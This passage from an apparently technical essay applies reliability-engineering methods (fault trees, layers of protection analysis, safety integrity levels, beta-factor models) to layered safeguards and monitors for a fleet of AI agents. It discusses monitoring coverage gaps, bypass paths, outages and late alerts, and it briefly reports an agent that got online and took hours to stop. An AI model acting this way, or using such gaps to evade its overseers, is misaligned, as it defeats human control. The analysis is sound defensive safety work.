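The bypass is also easy to miscount. It belongs in the tree twice, as a cause of classifier failure and of monitor failure, but it is one event. An analyst who adds 1% to each stage's failure rate and then multiplies the rates gets a joint miss rate of about 0.0022. The correct figure is about 0.0029, because an action that bypasses the classifier always bypasses the monitor too. Listing the cut sets avoids the mistake, since the bypass then appears only once, in the same cut set as a miss by refusal training.

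Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a report for the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that some OpenAI training runs were unmonitored when testing began in July. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports the evaluators' estimate that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal Codex agents, the share was 99.2%.

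METR estimated that a gap left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July, before OpenAI fixed it, Constantin reports. Coverage in those months was therefore about 89% at best. If both of the fleet's runtime stages had a gap that large, about 11 harmful actions a year would get through even with refusal training. OpenAI's figures describe only its monitor, and other safeguards may have covered some of what it missed.

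A company can measure its own coverage by comparing the number of actions its tools carried out with the number the monitor received. The company needs the count from its tools because the monitor's records include only the actions it received.

### Outages, late alerts and logging without power to stop

A safeguard misses every demand that arrives while it is down. If the fleet's classifier and monitor run on the same servers, and the servers are down for 44 hours a year, both safeguards are down together 0.5% of the time. About 5 demands arrive in those hours. If the agents keep working, refusal training misses half a demand a year on average, which is half the allowance.

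The company can remove this branch by making the agents stop whenever their safeguards fail, but it would lose 44 hours of work a year. OpenAI made this choice for the system that tracks and stops model workloads on its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output stops if that system goes down.

A safeguard can also work correctly but too slowly. An alert prevents harm only if:

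time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done

Each term on the left can use up the available time. When an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot in September, nearly all the delay came after a staff member acknowledged the alert. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that the training run should have stopped automatically but did not, so staff had to end it by hand. Control Room now halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This shortens the time to stop but not the first two terms, and an agent can delete a database in less than 35 seconds.

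If 5% of the fleet's demands would do damage before a reviewer could respond, the monitor and reviewer can't stop those demands, however accurate they are. Refusal training and the classifier together let through 1% of them, which adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the joint miss rate. Holding risky actions until the reviewer answers would remove this branch but would slow the work.

Ordinary AND and OR gates don't represent the order of events, so the analyst has to enter "the alert comes too late" as a separate event. Bittner and colleagues describe an alternative, the dynamic fault tree, which has a gate for events that must happen in a particular order.

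Some monitors can only record an agent's actions, which does not count as a catch. They may be able to read the agent's logs but not pause it, or the agent may be working in a customer's system where the company has no authority to intervene. If 2% of the fleet's actions can be recorded but not stopped, this adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the joint miss rate. If none of the actions could be stopped, the monitor and reviewer would catch nothing, and the joint miss rate could not fall below the 0.01 that refusal training and the classifier achieve together.

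### Adding up the fleet's tree

With these branches, the fleet's tree has six minimal cut sets. The table uses a 10% miss rate for each of the four safeguards and the invented figures above for the rest.

| Failures that together let a demand through | Probability per demand | Demands let through per year |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training misses, classifier misses, monitor misses | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 1 |
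| Refusal training misses, classifier misses, reviewer wrongly clears | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 1 |
| Refusal training misses, action bypasses both runtime stages | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 | 1 |
| Refusal training misses, both runtime stages are down | 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Refusal training misses, classifier misses, alert comes too late | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Refusal training misses, classifier misses, monitor can only log | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | 0.2 |
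| **Total** | **0.0042** | **4.2** |

The company should expect about 0.42 severe incidents a year, four times its limit. An exact calculation gives 3.9 demands instead of 4.2, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

The table also shows how much each possible improvement would help. A perfect classifier would eliminate every row in which the classifier misses, but 1.5 demands a year would still get through during outages or by the bypass, which exceeds the limit. Closing the bypass and stopping the agents during outages would still let through 2.7 a year, which is also too many. The company therefore has to both fix these gaps and improve its safeguards.

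Refusal training appears in every row, so halving its miss rate would halve the total. For the same reason, the total is ten times as high in a control analysis, at about 42 demands a year.

The total includes only the paths that someone thought to draw. An analyst working down from the top event can easily overlook a failure in a component that seems unimportant. McDermid and colleagues describe a complementary method, failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from the ways each component can fail and works up to the consequences. An analyst using this method might find that the queue carrying records to the fleet's monitor overflows at busy times and drops some of them. That would be another coverage gap, probably one missing from the tree.

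### Accidents in which no component fails

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection to fault trees. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents in complex systems come from interactions between components that all work as specified. Reliability and safety are therefore different properties, and a method that looks for failed components will overlook these accidents.

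One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a brief signal that sensors in the landing legs normally produced as the legs unfolded. Following its specification, the software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the lander was still above the surface. The legs and the software both behaved as their designers expected.

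The same can happen in the fleet. One agent opens a server to outside connections so that a contractor can run a test. Another moves customer records there because the server has spare space. The classifier correctly judges each action harmless on its own, but together they expose the records. A test of the classifier on single actions would count both judgments as correct, so its miss rate would not include such failures. The company may also have left these cases out of its estimate of 1,000 demands a year.

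McDermid and colleagues describe a related change in safety engineering. Engineers traditionally concentrated on failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. Autonomous vehicles made that assumption harder to defend, and the car industry now has a standard for "safety of the intended function", which covers harm a system can cause without malfunctioning. Whether a system is safe in this sense depends on where people use it. A humanoid robot that is safe in a factory, where the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, may be dangerous among frail residents in a care home.

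An analyst can add an interaction to a fault tree after discovering it. The fleet's company could include "two harmless actions combine to cause harm" as a basic event, although it would struggle to estimate the probability. Leveson's objection applies mainly to discovering the interactions, which drawing the tree does little to help with. Because the tree may be missing some paths, it gives stronger evidence that the company is over its limit than that it is within it. If the known paths already add up to 4.2 demands a year, the company has good reason to think it is over the limit, since unknown paths can only add to the total. A total of 0.9 would be weaker evidence that it is within the limit, because the missing paths might push the total over.

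Hazard analysis can find some of those paths. McDermid and colleagues mention hazard and operability studies, in which a team considers possible deviations from the intended function and how each might contribute to harm. Leveson's own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, begins with a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Applied to the command that pauses one of the fleet's agents, they might be:

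- **The command doesn't come.** The monitor stays silent while an agent deletes files.
- **The command itself causes harm.** It interrupts an agent halfway through moving a customer's database and leaves the records split between two systems.
- **The command comes at the wrong time.** The reviewer responds after the agent has sent the money.
- **The command ends too soon.** Staff restart the agent while the instruction that misled it is still in its working notes.

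The fault tree already includes the silent monitor and the late response. The interrupted database move is new, and it occurs when every safeguard has worked. It also complicates the remedy for outages, because stopping all the agents at once could interrupt hundreds of such moves. The analysis gives no probability for this, but it leads to a design requirement that an agent must finish or undo any database change before it pauses.

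Developers would also need to repeat such an analysis as their systems change. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reviewed published work on safety cases (structured safety arguments) for frontier AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They found that most of it focuses on testing at deployment and gives little attention to identifying hazards over the system's whole life. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that testing is only one step in the safety argument. Their criticism covers only published proposals, so developers may do more internally. Following their advice for the fleet would mean reviewing the hazards whenever the agents get a new tool, because that is when a bypass like the one that used up the whole allowance is most likely to appear.

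## Dividing the allowed miss rate among the safeguards

The fleet's fault tree adds up to 4.2 harmful actions a year, and the limit is 1. To close the gap, the company has to assign its teams required catch rates for refusal training, the classifier, the monitor and the reviewer, and a ceiling on the traffic that bypasses them. The calculations here optimistically assume that the safeguards miss independently. Correcting for safeguards that fail together makes the requirements stricter.

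The fault tree's gates give two rules for dividing the allowed miss rate. The rates for alternative paths to harm add up, so if the total allowance is 0.001 of demands and the bypass may let through 0.0002, all the other paths together may let through 0.0008. The miss rates of successive barriers multiply, so the company can reach 0.001 with miss rates of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, or with 0.1 at each of three barriers.

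### Equal shares

The simplest choice is to give every stage the same miss rate, p. On the main path, where a demand passes through all three stages, p³ = 0.001, so p = 0.1. Refusal training and the classifier must each catch 90% of the demands that reach them. The monitor and the reviewer must reach 90% as a pair, which requires about 95% from each.

This leaves nothing for traffic that bypasses the classifier and the monitor. Suppose the company reserves a fifth of the allowance, 0.0002, for that path. The three stages then share 0.0008, and each may miss the cube root of that, about 0.093. This raises each stage's required catch rate only from 90% to 90.7%. Demands that take the bypass still face refusal training, which misses 9.3% of them, so the share of traffic that may bypass is 0.0002 ÷ 0.093, or about 0.2%. The fleet's bypass currently carries 1%, about five times that limit.

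The company can close the outage path by stopping the agents whenever their safeguards go down. Late alerts and actions that the monitor can only log are harder to remove. In the fleet's tree they account for 5% and 2% of demands, so the monitor's stage can stop at most 93%. To reach 90.7% overall, the monitor and the reviewer would each have to catch about 98.8% of the rest. Speeding up responses may be easier than reaching those catch rates.

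A control analysis assumes refusal training catches nothing, so the miss rates of the other two stages must multiply to at most 0.0008, or about 0.028 each. The classifier, which is the first stage, must therefore catch 97.2%. The second stage works only if the monitor and the reviewer both succeed, so each must catch about 98.6%. No more than 0.02% of traffic may bypass these safeguards.

### The cheapest division

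Some safeguards cost more to improve than others. Suppose that a stage with miss rate p costs c/p, where c is larger for stages that are expensive to improve. Halving a stage's miss rate then doubles its cost. The company wants the lowest total for a fixed joint miss rate:

minimise c₁/p₁ + c₂/p₂ + c₃/p₃, with p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 0.001

Cutting any stage's miss rate by 1% lowers the joint miss rate by 1% and raises spending on that stage by about 1%. If the company spends more on one stage than on another, it can save money without changing the joint miss rate by allowing more misses at the first and fewer at the second. Total spending is lowest when the company spends the same on each stage, so **each stage's miss rate should be proportional to its c**.

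If refusal training and the classifier each have a c of 1, and the monitor and its reviewers together have a c of 8 because people are expensive, the miss rates are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4. Each stage then costs 20 units, for a total of 60. Setting all three miss rates to 0.1 would cost 10 + 10 + 80 = 100 units.

The cheaper division depends more on its assumptions. If refusal training stopped nothing, 20 harmful actions a year would get past the other two stages, compared with 10 under equal shares. Human review also adds little value under the formula, because refusal training and the classifier could meet the limit alone for 63 units, with miss rates of about 0.032 each. A company might reasonably pay more to keep human review, because people may notice what two language models both overlook. The calculation leaves out this benefit because it assumes that each stage's misses are independent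 of the others'.

Real costs also stop following c/p once the miss rate gets low enough. If no amount of spending can get the classifier's miss rate below 0.08, the company fixes it there, and the miss rates of the other two stages must multiply to 0.001 ÷ 0.08 = 0.0125. The same proportional rule gives refusal training a miss rate of about 0.04 and the monitor's stage about 0.32.

### Apportionment in reliability handbooks

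Engineers have divided system requirements in this way for decades, and call it apportionment or allocation. Messer (1970) treated it as minimising cost subject to a constraint on the whole system. *MIL-HDBK-338B*, the US military's handbook on electronic reliability, describes several methods, mostly for series systems, which fail if any one part fails. The fleet's monitor and reviewer form a series system, but its three stages do not.

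With equal apportionment, the reliability required of each of n parts is the nth root of the reliability required overall. For a radio with a transmitter, a receiver and a coder to have a reliability of 0.729, each part needs a reliability of 0.9. According to the handbook, a "prime weakness" of this method is that the goals don't account for how difficult each one is to achieve.

Another method, which the handbook credits to the ARINC Research Corporation, starts from observed failure rates and gives each part the same share of the allowed failures as it has of the current ones. If three parts fail 3, 1 and 4 times per thousand hours, and the system is allowed 5 failures in that time, the parts would be allowed 1.875, 0.625 and 2.5. Applying this method to the six paths in the fleet's tree would cut each path's contribution to about 24% of its current level. Refusal training appears in every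 path, so the company could achieve this by cutting refusal training's miss rate from 10% to 2.4%.

When there are no failure data, engineers can rate each part from 1 to 10 for intricacy, immaturity of the technology, operating time and harshness of the environment. They multiply each part's four ratings and divide the allowed failures among the parts in proportion to the results. In the handbook's example, the guidance unit scores 10 for both intricacy and immaturity and is allowed 284 of the total 878 failures per million hours, while the structure is allowed 73.

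The handbook's last method minimises the effort spent on improvement, assuming the same effort function for every part. It raises the weakest parts to a common level and leaves the strong ones alone. If the fleet's monitor catches 80% and its reviewer 97%, and the pair needs to reach 90%, the company should improve the monitor to about 93% and leave the reviewer as it is.

None of these methods guarantees that anyone can build safeguards with the required catch rates. *MIL-HDBK-338B* treats an allocation as a guide to whether a design is feasible, so if a part can't meet its share, engineers redesign the system and allocate again, or go back to the customer. The British *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* advises leaving a margin in each specification for shortfalls. With a target catch rate of 92% instead of 90% for each of the fleet's three stages, the joint miss rate would be about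 0.0005, half the allowance.

### Layers of protection analysis

Chemical plants use a method much closer to the fleet's problem. In layers of protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst takes one accident scenario, such as a tank overflowing, and estimates how often something starts it. The analyst multiplies that frequency by each protective layer's probability of failure on demand, which is a miss rate under another name. As AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, outlines the method, the analyst then judges whether the plant needs another layer. Analysts also multiply by "conditional modifiers", such as the chance that escaping vapour ignites. For the fleet, with equal shares and no bypass, the calculation would be:

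1,000 demands × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 chance of a severe incident = 0.1 a year

The arithmetic is easy, so most of the method's rules concern what an analyst may count as a layer. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines a layer as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario without being affected by the event that started it or by any other layer. The process industry's standard, BS EN 61511, sets four tests for a layer, which Chambers and Pearson of Britain's safety authorities list in a 2011 paper. It must be specific to one hazardous event, independent of every other layer the analyst counts, dependable, and open to regular checks that it still works.

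For the fleet, these tests would exclude a general policy that staff should watch for odd behaviour, because it is not specific. A monitor that runs on the same model as the classifier would have trouble passing the independence test. AIChE also requires access security, which a monitor would lack if the agents could edit its settings, and management of change, which it would lack if engineers could replace its model without repeating the tests.

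Standards also cap the credit for equipment not built to a safety standard. Chambers and Pearson (2011) explain in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* that a plant's ordinary control system, as a protective layer, may count as reducing risk by a factor of at most 10. The cap applies even if a detailed calculation gives a better figure.

An AI company could adopt the same rule and credit no safeguard with a catch rate above 90% until it had strong evidence. The fleet's three stages would then meet the limit only if each had a miss rate of exactly 0.1 and there were no other paths to harm. The cheapest division would break the rule because it relies on two stages that each catch 95%. In a control analysis, two stages capped at 90% would leave a joint miss rate of 0.01, ten times the limit, so the company would need a third runtime barrier.

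### Credit that reviewers rejected

In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed and the vapour exploded. Operators of similar sites then submitted LOPA studies of their own tanks, which let British regulators see how companies apply these rules. Chambers, Wilday and Turner examined 15 of these studies, seven in detail, in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (2009).

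Many of the studies did not show that their layers were independent. Two layers often appeared to share the same level gauge or logic controller. One company counted the failure of its tank gauge as the event that started the accident, then counted the gauge's alarm as protection against it. It also multiplied its risk estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, a tenfold reduction that the reviewers said it could not claim.

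Most studies also took a failure probability of 0.1 for gauges and for operators' responses from the standard, without evidence from the site. Only one tested how much its conclusion depended on such assumptions. Some companies correctly treated an alarm and the operator who responds to it as a single layer, and combined their two failure probabilities of 0.1 into 0.19. The fleet's monitor and reviewer combine in the same way.

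A second review found similar mistakes. In one study, an operator read the tank's level and a colleague checked it by dipping the tank. The company gave each an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get 1 in a million. Chambers and Pearson objected that two people who work together at the same site are likely to influence each other, and that 1 in 1,000 was optimistic. They also found studies that described an alarm as a complete layer without specifying who would respond or how the flow of fuel would stop.

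Both reviews assessed documents, and the earlier one accepted the companies' descriptions without question, so neither measures how well the tanks were protected. Eleven of the 15 earlier studies recommended a new or replacement protection system built to a safety standard, so a flawed analysis did not always lead to complacency. Specialists keep making these mistakes, however. In *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?*, Dowell (2010) reports frequent confusion about the rules over more than 15 years of working with the method.

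Such mistakes can also cause accidents. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a unit whose overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system. When the control system failed, the protection failed too, and petrol escaped. An analyst who multiplied the two systems' failure probabilities would have counted one barrier twice.

### Bands instead of exact figures

Engineers seldom know a failure probability to two digits, so some standards allocate requirements in bands. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the limits for each level for systems that act on demand. The last column converts these limits into misses.

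| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Misses per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | 10 to just under 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | 1 to just under 10 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | 0.1 to just under 1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 |

If the stages miss independently, their levels add. Three SIL 1 stages have a joint miss rate below 0.001 wherever each falls within the band, and so do one SIL 1 stage and one SIL 2 stage. Two SIL 1 stages might reach 0.001 or might miss almost 1 demand in 100, so the company could not rely on the band alone.

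These bands are too wide to show differences that matter for cost. Miss rates of 0.02 and 0.09 are both SIL 1, and the 0.4 that the cheapest division gives to human review is too high for any level. A SIL also determines how rigorously engineers must develop and operate the system, so an AI company that used only the bands to round off its requirements could not claim that its classifier was "SIL 1" in the standard's sense. Such a claim may become easier to make for some software under the standard's third edition, which should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft on the website of BSI, Britain's standards body, applies to one class of AI software directly and to a second with additional requirements.

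Carmakers explicitly split safety levels among components. Their standard, ISO 26262, grades hazards from ASIL A (the least strict "automotive safety integrity level") to ASIL D. If a hazard occurs only when two components fail independently, each component can have a lower level than the hazard. *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes* (Parker, Godof and colleagues, 2018) expresses the rule as a sum. Routine quality management counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the components' levels must add up to at least the hazard's level.

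Parker and colleagues give the example of a car that loses its rear brakes, an ASIL C hazard, if two batteries both fail. Assigning the batteries levels A and B would satisfy the rule, as would assigning level C to one and routine quality management to the other. With relative development costs of 10, 20, 40 and 50 for levels A to D, the first option costs 30 and the second 40. However, the same two failures would also disable all four brakes, an ASIL D hazard, so the levels must add up to 4, and the cheapest pair becomes two Bs, at 40. The braking system has 11,573 minimal cut sets across six hazards, so the researchers use a computer to search for the cheapest valid combination. The fleet's company would face the same complication if its classifier guarded against both severe incidents and catastrophes, because the stricter limit would determine the classifier's requirement.

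According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), components that are not sufficiently independent must each keep the hazard's original level under this rule. D'Ambrosio and Debouk (2013) write in *ASIL Decomposition* that the method concerns systematic failures, such as design errors, and does not lower the targets for random hardware faults. They found that companies applied it inconsistently, and not always as the standard intended.

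The distinction between random and systematic failures raises doubt about whether a miss rate can be divided among AI safeguards. A classifier misses a demand because of what it learned, not because it has worn out, and it may miss the same demand every time. Parker and colleagues note that as software spread, maximum failure probabilities were no longer enough to state safety requirements. The *Applied R&M Manual* warns that engineers can't apportion reliability to software as they do to hardware, because software doesn't fail with age.

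The fleet's requirements avoid part of this difficulty because they are shares of demands, not failures per hour. If one disguise always defeats the classifier and 10% of demands use it, the classifier misses at least 10% of demands. That figure is meaningful, but it depends on the demands as much as on the classifier, and it will rise if more demands use the disguise.

### Components that several safeguards need

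The classifier and the monitor may both depend on one login service or one group of servers. If that shared component fails, both barriers fail, so it needs a share of the allowed miss rate even though it is not a barrier itself. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) gives Google's rule of thumb for critical dependencies, which are those whose malfunction causes the service itself to malfunction. They need an "extra 9" of availability, so a service that aims to work 99.99% of the time needs critical dependencies that work 99.999% of the time.

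The rule comes from division. A service typically has 5 to 10 critical dependencies. If its owners allot them half of its permitted downtime, each gets between a twentieth and a tenth of the total. In the article's worked example, a 99.99% target allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. Five dependencies use 26 minutes, which leaves 27 for the service's own faults. Treynor and colleagues count a dependency once, even if several parts of the service use it. The fleet's bypass likewise belongs in the calculation only once.

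Suppose the fleet's company wants to keep its agents working during outages. Following Google's rule, it could give the shared servers a tenth of the allowed miss rate, or 0.0001. Refusal training still stops 90% of demands during an outage, so the servers may be down for 0.1% of the year, which is almost nine hours, compared with 44 hours now. A control analysis gives refusal training no credit, so the permitted downtime falls to 53 minutes.

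These calculations are rough. AWS's *Availability with dependencies*, Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, treats multiplied availabilities as order-of-magnitude estimates. Treynor and colleagues make a similar point about backup copies. In theory, three copies of a data store that each work 99.9% of the time are all down together only a billionth of the time. Real failures are never completely uncorrelated, so the true figure is far worse, though still much better than for a single copy.

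### A false-alarm limit for each safeguard

The company could meet any catch rate by blocking everything, so each safeguard also needs a limit on its false alarms. Adding barriers makes misses rarer but false alarms more common, because a harmless action goes ahead only if every barrier lets it through:

combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ) ≈ f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

If refusal training, the classifier and an automatic monitor each block 0.1% of harmless actions, together they block about 0.3%, or 300,000 a year. This affects long tasks most. An agent that needs 200 harmless actions to finish a job has about a 45% chance of having at least one blocked, if the false alarms are spread at random.

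Having a reviewer check the monitor's flags changes this sum, because the stage then blocks a harmless action only if the monitor flags it and the reviewer wrongly confirms the flag. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of false flags, the stage blocks 0.005% of harmless actions instead of 0.1%. But the stage's catch rate also falls, and reviewers have to read about 100,000 false flags a year. The monitor therefore needs a separate limit on how many actions it flags, based on how many the reviewers can read.

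The company can divide a false-alarm limit into shares that add up to the total. If it accepts wrongly blocking 0.1% of harmless actions and splits that equally among three stages, each stage can wrongly block about 0.033%. The classifier's specification would then require it to catch at least 90% of demands and block at most 0.033% of harmless actions. Without the second requirement, a team could meet the first with a classifier that blocks too many harmless actions to be usable.

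One classifier can meet both halves if its scores separate harmful actions from harmless ones well enough. The table assumes that the scores for harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width, with centres 4.37 standard deviations apart. Each row shows the same classifier with a different threshold, the score at which it blocks an action.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Harmless actions blocked per year | Joint miss rate allowed for the other two stages |
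|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.021% | 21,000 | 0.005 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.32% | 320,000 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 2.0% | 2 million | 0.1 |

Lowering the classifier's threshold brings steeply diminishing returns. About 100 demands a year reach the classifier after refusal training. Raising its catch rate from 80% to 90% stops 10 more of them and blocks 79,000 more harmless actions, or about 8,000 for each extra catch. That ratio rises to about 44,000 between 90% and 95%, and to more than 400,000 between 95% and 99%.

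This classifier can't meet the specification because it catches only about 83% of demands at a false-alarm rate of 0.033%. The company could build a better classifier, accept more false alarms, or require the other stages to catch more. In the last case, refusal training and the monitor's stage would each have to catch a little over 92% instead of 90%, without exceeding their own false-alarm limits.

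The company can also use the cost-based method to minimize false alarms. For a given joint miss rate, it has the fewest false alarms when cutting any stage's miss rate by a further 1% would add the same number of false alarms. If that cut would add 500 false alarms at the classifier and 5,000 at the monitor, the company should lower the classifier's threshold and raise the monitor's.

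## Correcting the requirements for safeguards that fail together

The catch rates that the fleet's company gave its teams assume that the safeguards miss independently. How much this assumption matters depends on how the company measures the miss rates. If it tests each stage only on demands that got past the earlier stages, the miss rates multiply exactly, whether or not the safeguards miss independently. Suppose refusal training misses 10% of demands, the classifier misses 30% of those, and the monitor and reviewer together miss half of the demands that get past both. The joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015.

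*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that researchers normally evaluate each AI safeguard alone. The same classifier might miss only 10% of demands in such a test, because most demands are easier than the ones that refusal training lets through. Each miss rate below is likewise the share of all demands that a stage would miss if it were the only one, so anyone who multiplies these rates has to correct for dependence.

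### Bounds that need no assumption

Any demand that all the safeguards miss is also missed by the best one, so the joint miss rate can't exceed the smallest single miss rate. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) uses this bound for gates on agents' actions. The joint miss rate also has a lower bound, but it is above zero only when the safeguards are poor. For example, if two safeguards each miss 60% of demands, at least 20% of demands must get past both, because the two miss rates add up to 120%.

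For the fleet's three stages, which each miss 10%, these bounds allow any joint miss rate from 0 to 0.1. The worst case is 100 harmful actions and 10 severe incidents a year, a hundred times the limit. A company that assumed nothing about dependence would need one stage that catches 99.9% of demands on its own, and the other stages would add nothing to its argument.

### The exact formula for two safeguards

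With two safeguards, one more number settles the matter. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same demands, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

**joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))**

The first term is the joint miss rate when the safeguards fail independently (r = 0). If two safeguards each miss 10% of demands and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, both miss 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6% of demands instead of 1%. The second safeguard misses 10% of all demands but 46% of those the first one missed.

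The correction is proportionally largest for good safeguards. In a control analysis, each of the fleet's two remaining stages would have to catch 96.8% of demands to reach a joint miss rate of 0.001 if they failed independently. The requirement rises to 99.1% with a correlation of 0.1 and to 99.75% with a correlation of 0.4.

The correlation between two safeguards' misses is hard to interpret without their miss rates. It can reach 1 only if the miss rates are equal. Otherwise, its maximum is √(p₁(1 − p₂) ÷ (p₂(1 − p₁))), where p₁ is the smaller rate and p₂ the larger. For safeguards that miss 2% and 10%, the maximum is about 0.43, and at that value the weaker one misses everything that the better one misses. A correlation of 0.4 is therefore moderate for two safeguards that each miss 10%, but close to the maximum for this pair.

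The formula also requires both safeguards to evaluate the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that deployed safeguards often run in sequence, and a safeguard that alters a prompt changes the input to the next.

Correlations between pairs of stages don't determine how often three stages all miss. If each of the fleet's three stages misses 10% and every pair jointly misses 4.6%, all three together could miss anything from 0 to 4.6%. The company has to measure that rate directly or adopt a model of why safeguards fail together.

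### The beta-factor model

The model that engineers use most often divides a component's failures into two groups. A share β, the beta factor, comes from common causes that defeat all the components at once. The remaining failures are independent. For n stages with the same miss rate p:

**joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ**

On a fault tree, the common cause is a single event that is enough to cause the harm, so it forms a cut set by itself. For the fleet, the common cause might be a request in a language that was rare in the training data of every model involved.

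Suppose β is 0.05 for the fleet. The common cause then contributes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the independent misses contribute 0.095³, or about 0.0009. The joint miss rate is about 0.006, six times the allowance, so the company should expect nearly 0.6 severe incidents a year. The common cause alone lets through 5 harmful actions a year, more than the 4.2 from all six paths in the original fault tree.

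| Beta factor | Joint miss rate if each of three stages misses 10% | Catch rate each stage needs for a joint miss rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 93.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.0059 | 98.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0107 | 99.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.0205 | 99.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.0402 | 99.75% |

With β at 0.05, each stage has to catch about 98% of demands instead of 90%, or 98.4% in a control analysis. The classifier from the false-alarm calculation could reach 98% if the company lowered its threshold, but it would then block about 1 million harmless actions a year instead of 100,000. The monitor and the reviewer would each have to catch about 99%, and their stage would still fall short of 98% unless the company also fixed the late alerts and log-only actions that now limit it to 93%.

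Adding stages does little once the common cause accounts for most joint misses. With β at 0.05 and a 10% miss rate for each stage, two stages have a joint miss rate of 0.014, three have 0.0059, four have 0.0051 and five have 0.0050. Five independent stages would reach 0.00001. The joint rate can't fall below βp, which is 0.005 here, however many stages the company adds.

This makes the limit much harder to meet under the rule borrowed from chemical plants, that no safeguard gets credit for catching more than 90%. Three such stages could meet the limit only if β were zero, and four only if β were below about 0.009. Otherwise the company would have to reduce the number of demands. With a joint miss rate of 0.0059, the fleet could face about 170 demands a year instead of 1,000.

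### Does beta stay constant as safeguards improve?

The required 98% also assumes that shared misses become rarer at the same rate as other misses. Littlewood (1996) questions this in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. Shared faults may differ in kind from the faults of a single component. If so, better components would fail less often, but a larger proportion of their failures would be shared. He found little hard evidence either way.

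Suppose the fleet's three teams cut their miss rates from 10% to 2% by fixing only the misses peculiar to their own stage. The common cause still makes all three stages miss on 0.5% of demands, so β rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The joint miss rate falls only from 0.0059 to 0.0050, even though every team met its target. A team can avoid this by giving priority to demands that the other stages also miss. To identify those demands, the teams need to test on the same cases and compare results.

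The basic model also treats every common cause as defeating all the stages, when many would defeat only some. Suppose the fleet's classifier and monitor are built on the same language model, and a fifth of each one's misses come from weaknesses inherited from that model. These shared weaknesses let 2% of demands past both. If refusal training independently misses 10% of those, 0.2% of all demands get through, which is twice the allowance.

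Extensions of the model handle such cases. The alpha-factor model uses separate shares for events that defeat exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. In the binomial failure rate model, each component has some probability of failing when a shock occurs. The PDS method, which Norway's offshore industry uses, keeps β for a pair and multiplies it by a correction that depends on the number of components and how many must work. All three need more data than the basic model, and the data are scarce.

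### Where engineers get their beta values

The value of 0.05 for the fleet was an assumption. Engineers in hazardous industries often use a checklist to estimate β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes several, beginning with Humphreys' method of 1987. That method weights eight features of a system's design, operation and environment by expert judgement and gives a β between 0.01% and 30%. Britain's nuclear industry uses a method derived from it, the Unified Partial Method.

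The checklist in IEC 61508 has about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, differences in technology, staff training, and control of temperature and humidity. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β of 0.5% to 5% for logic units, or 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The 61508 Association uses 10% for a pressure transmitter in a worked example. The checklist responds only coarsely to improvements, and according to Hauge and colleagues, an engineer who separates two redundant components may find that β has not changed.

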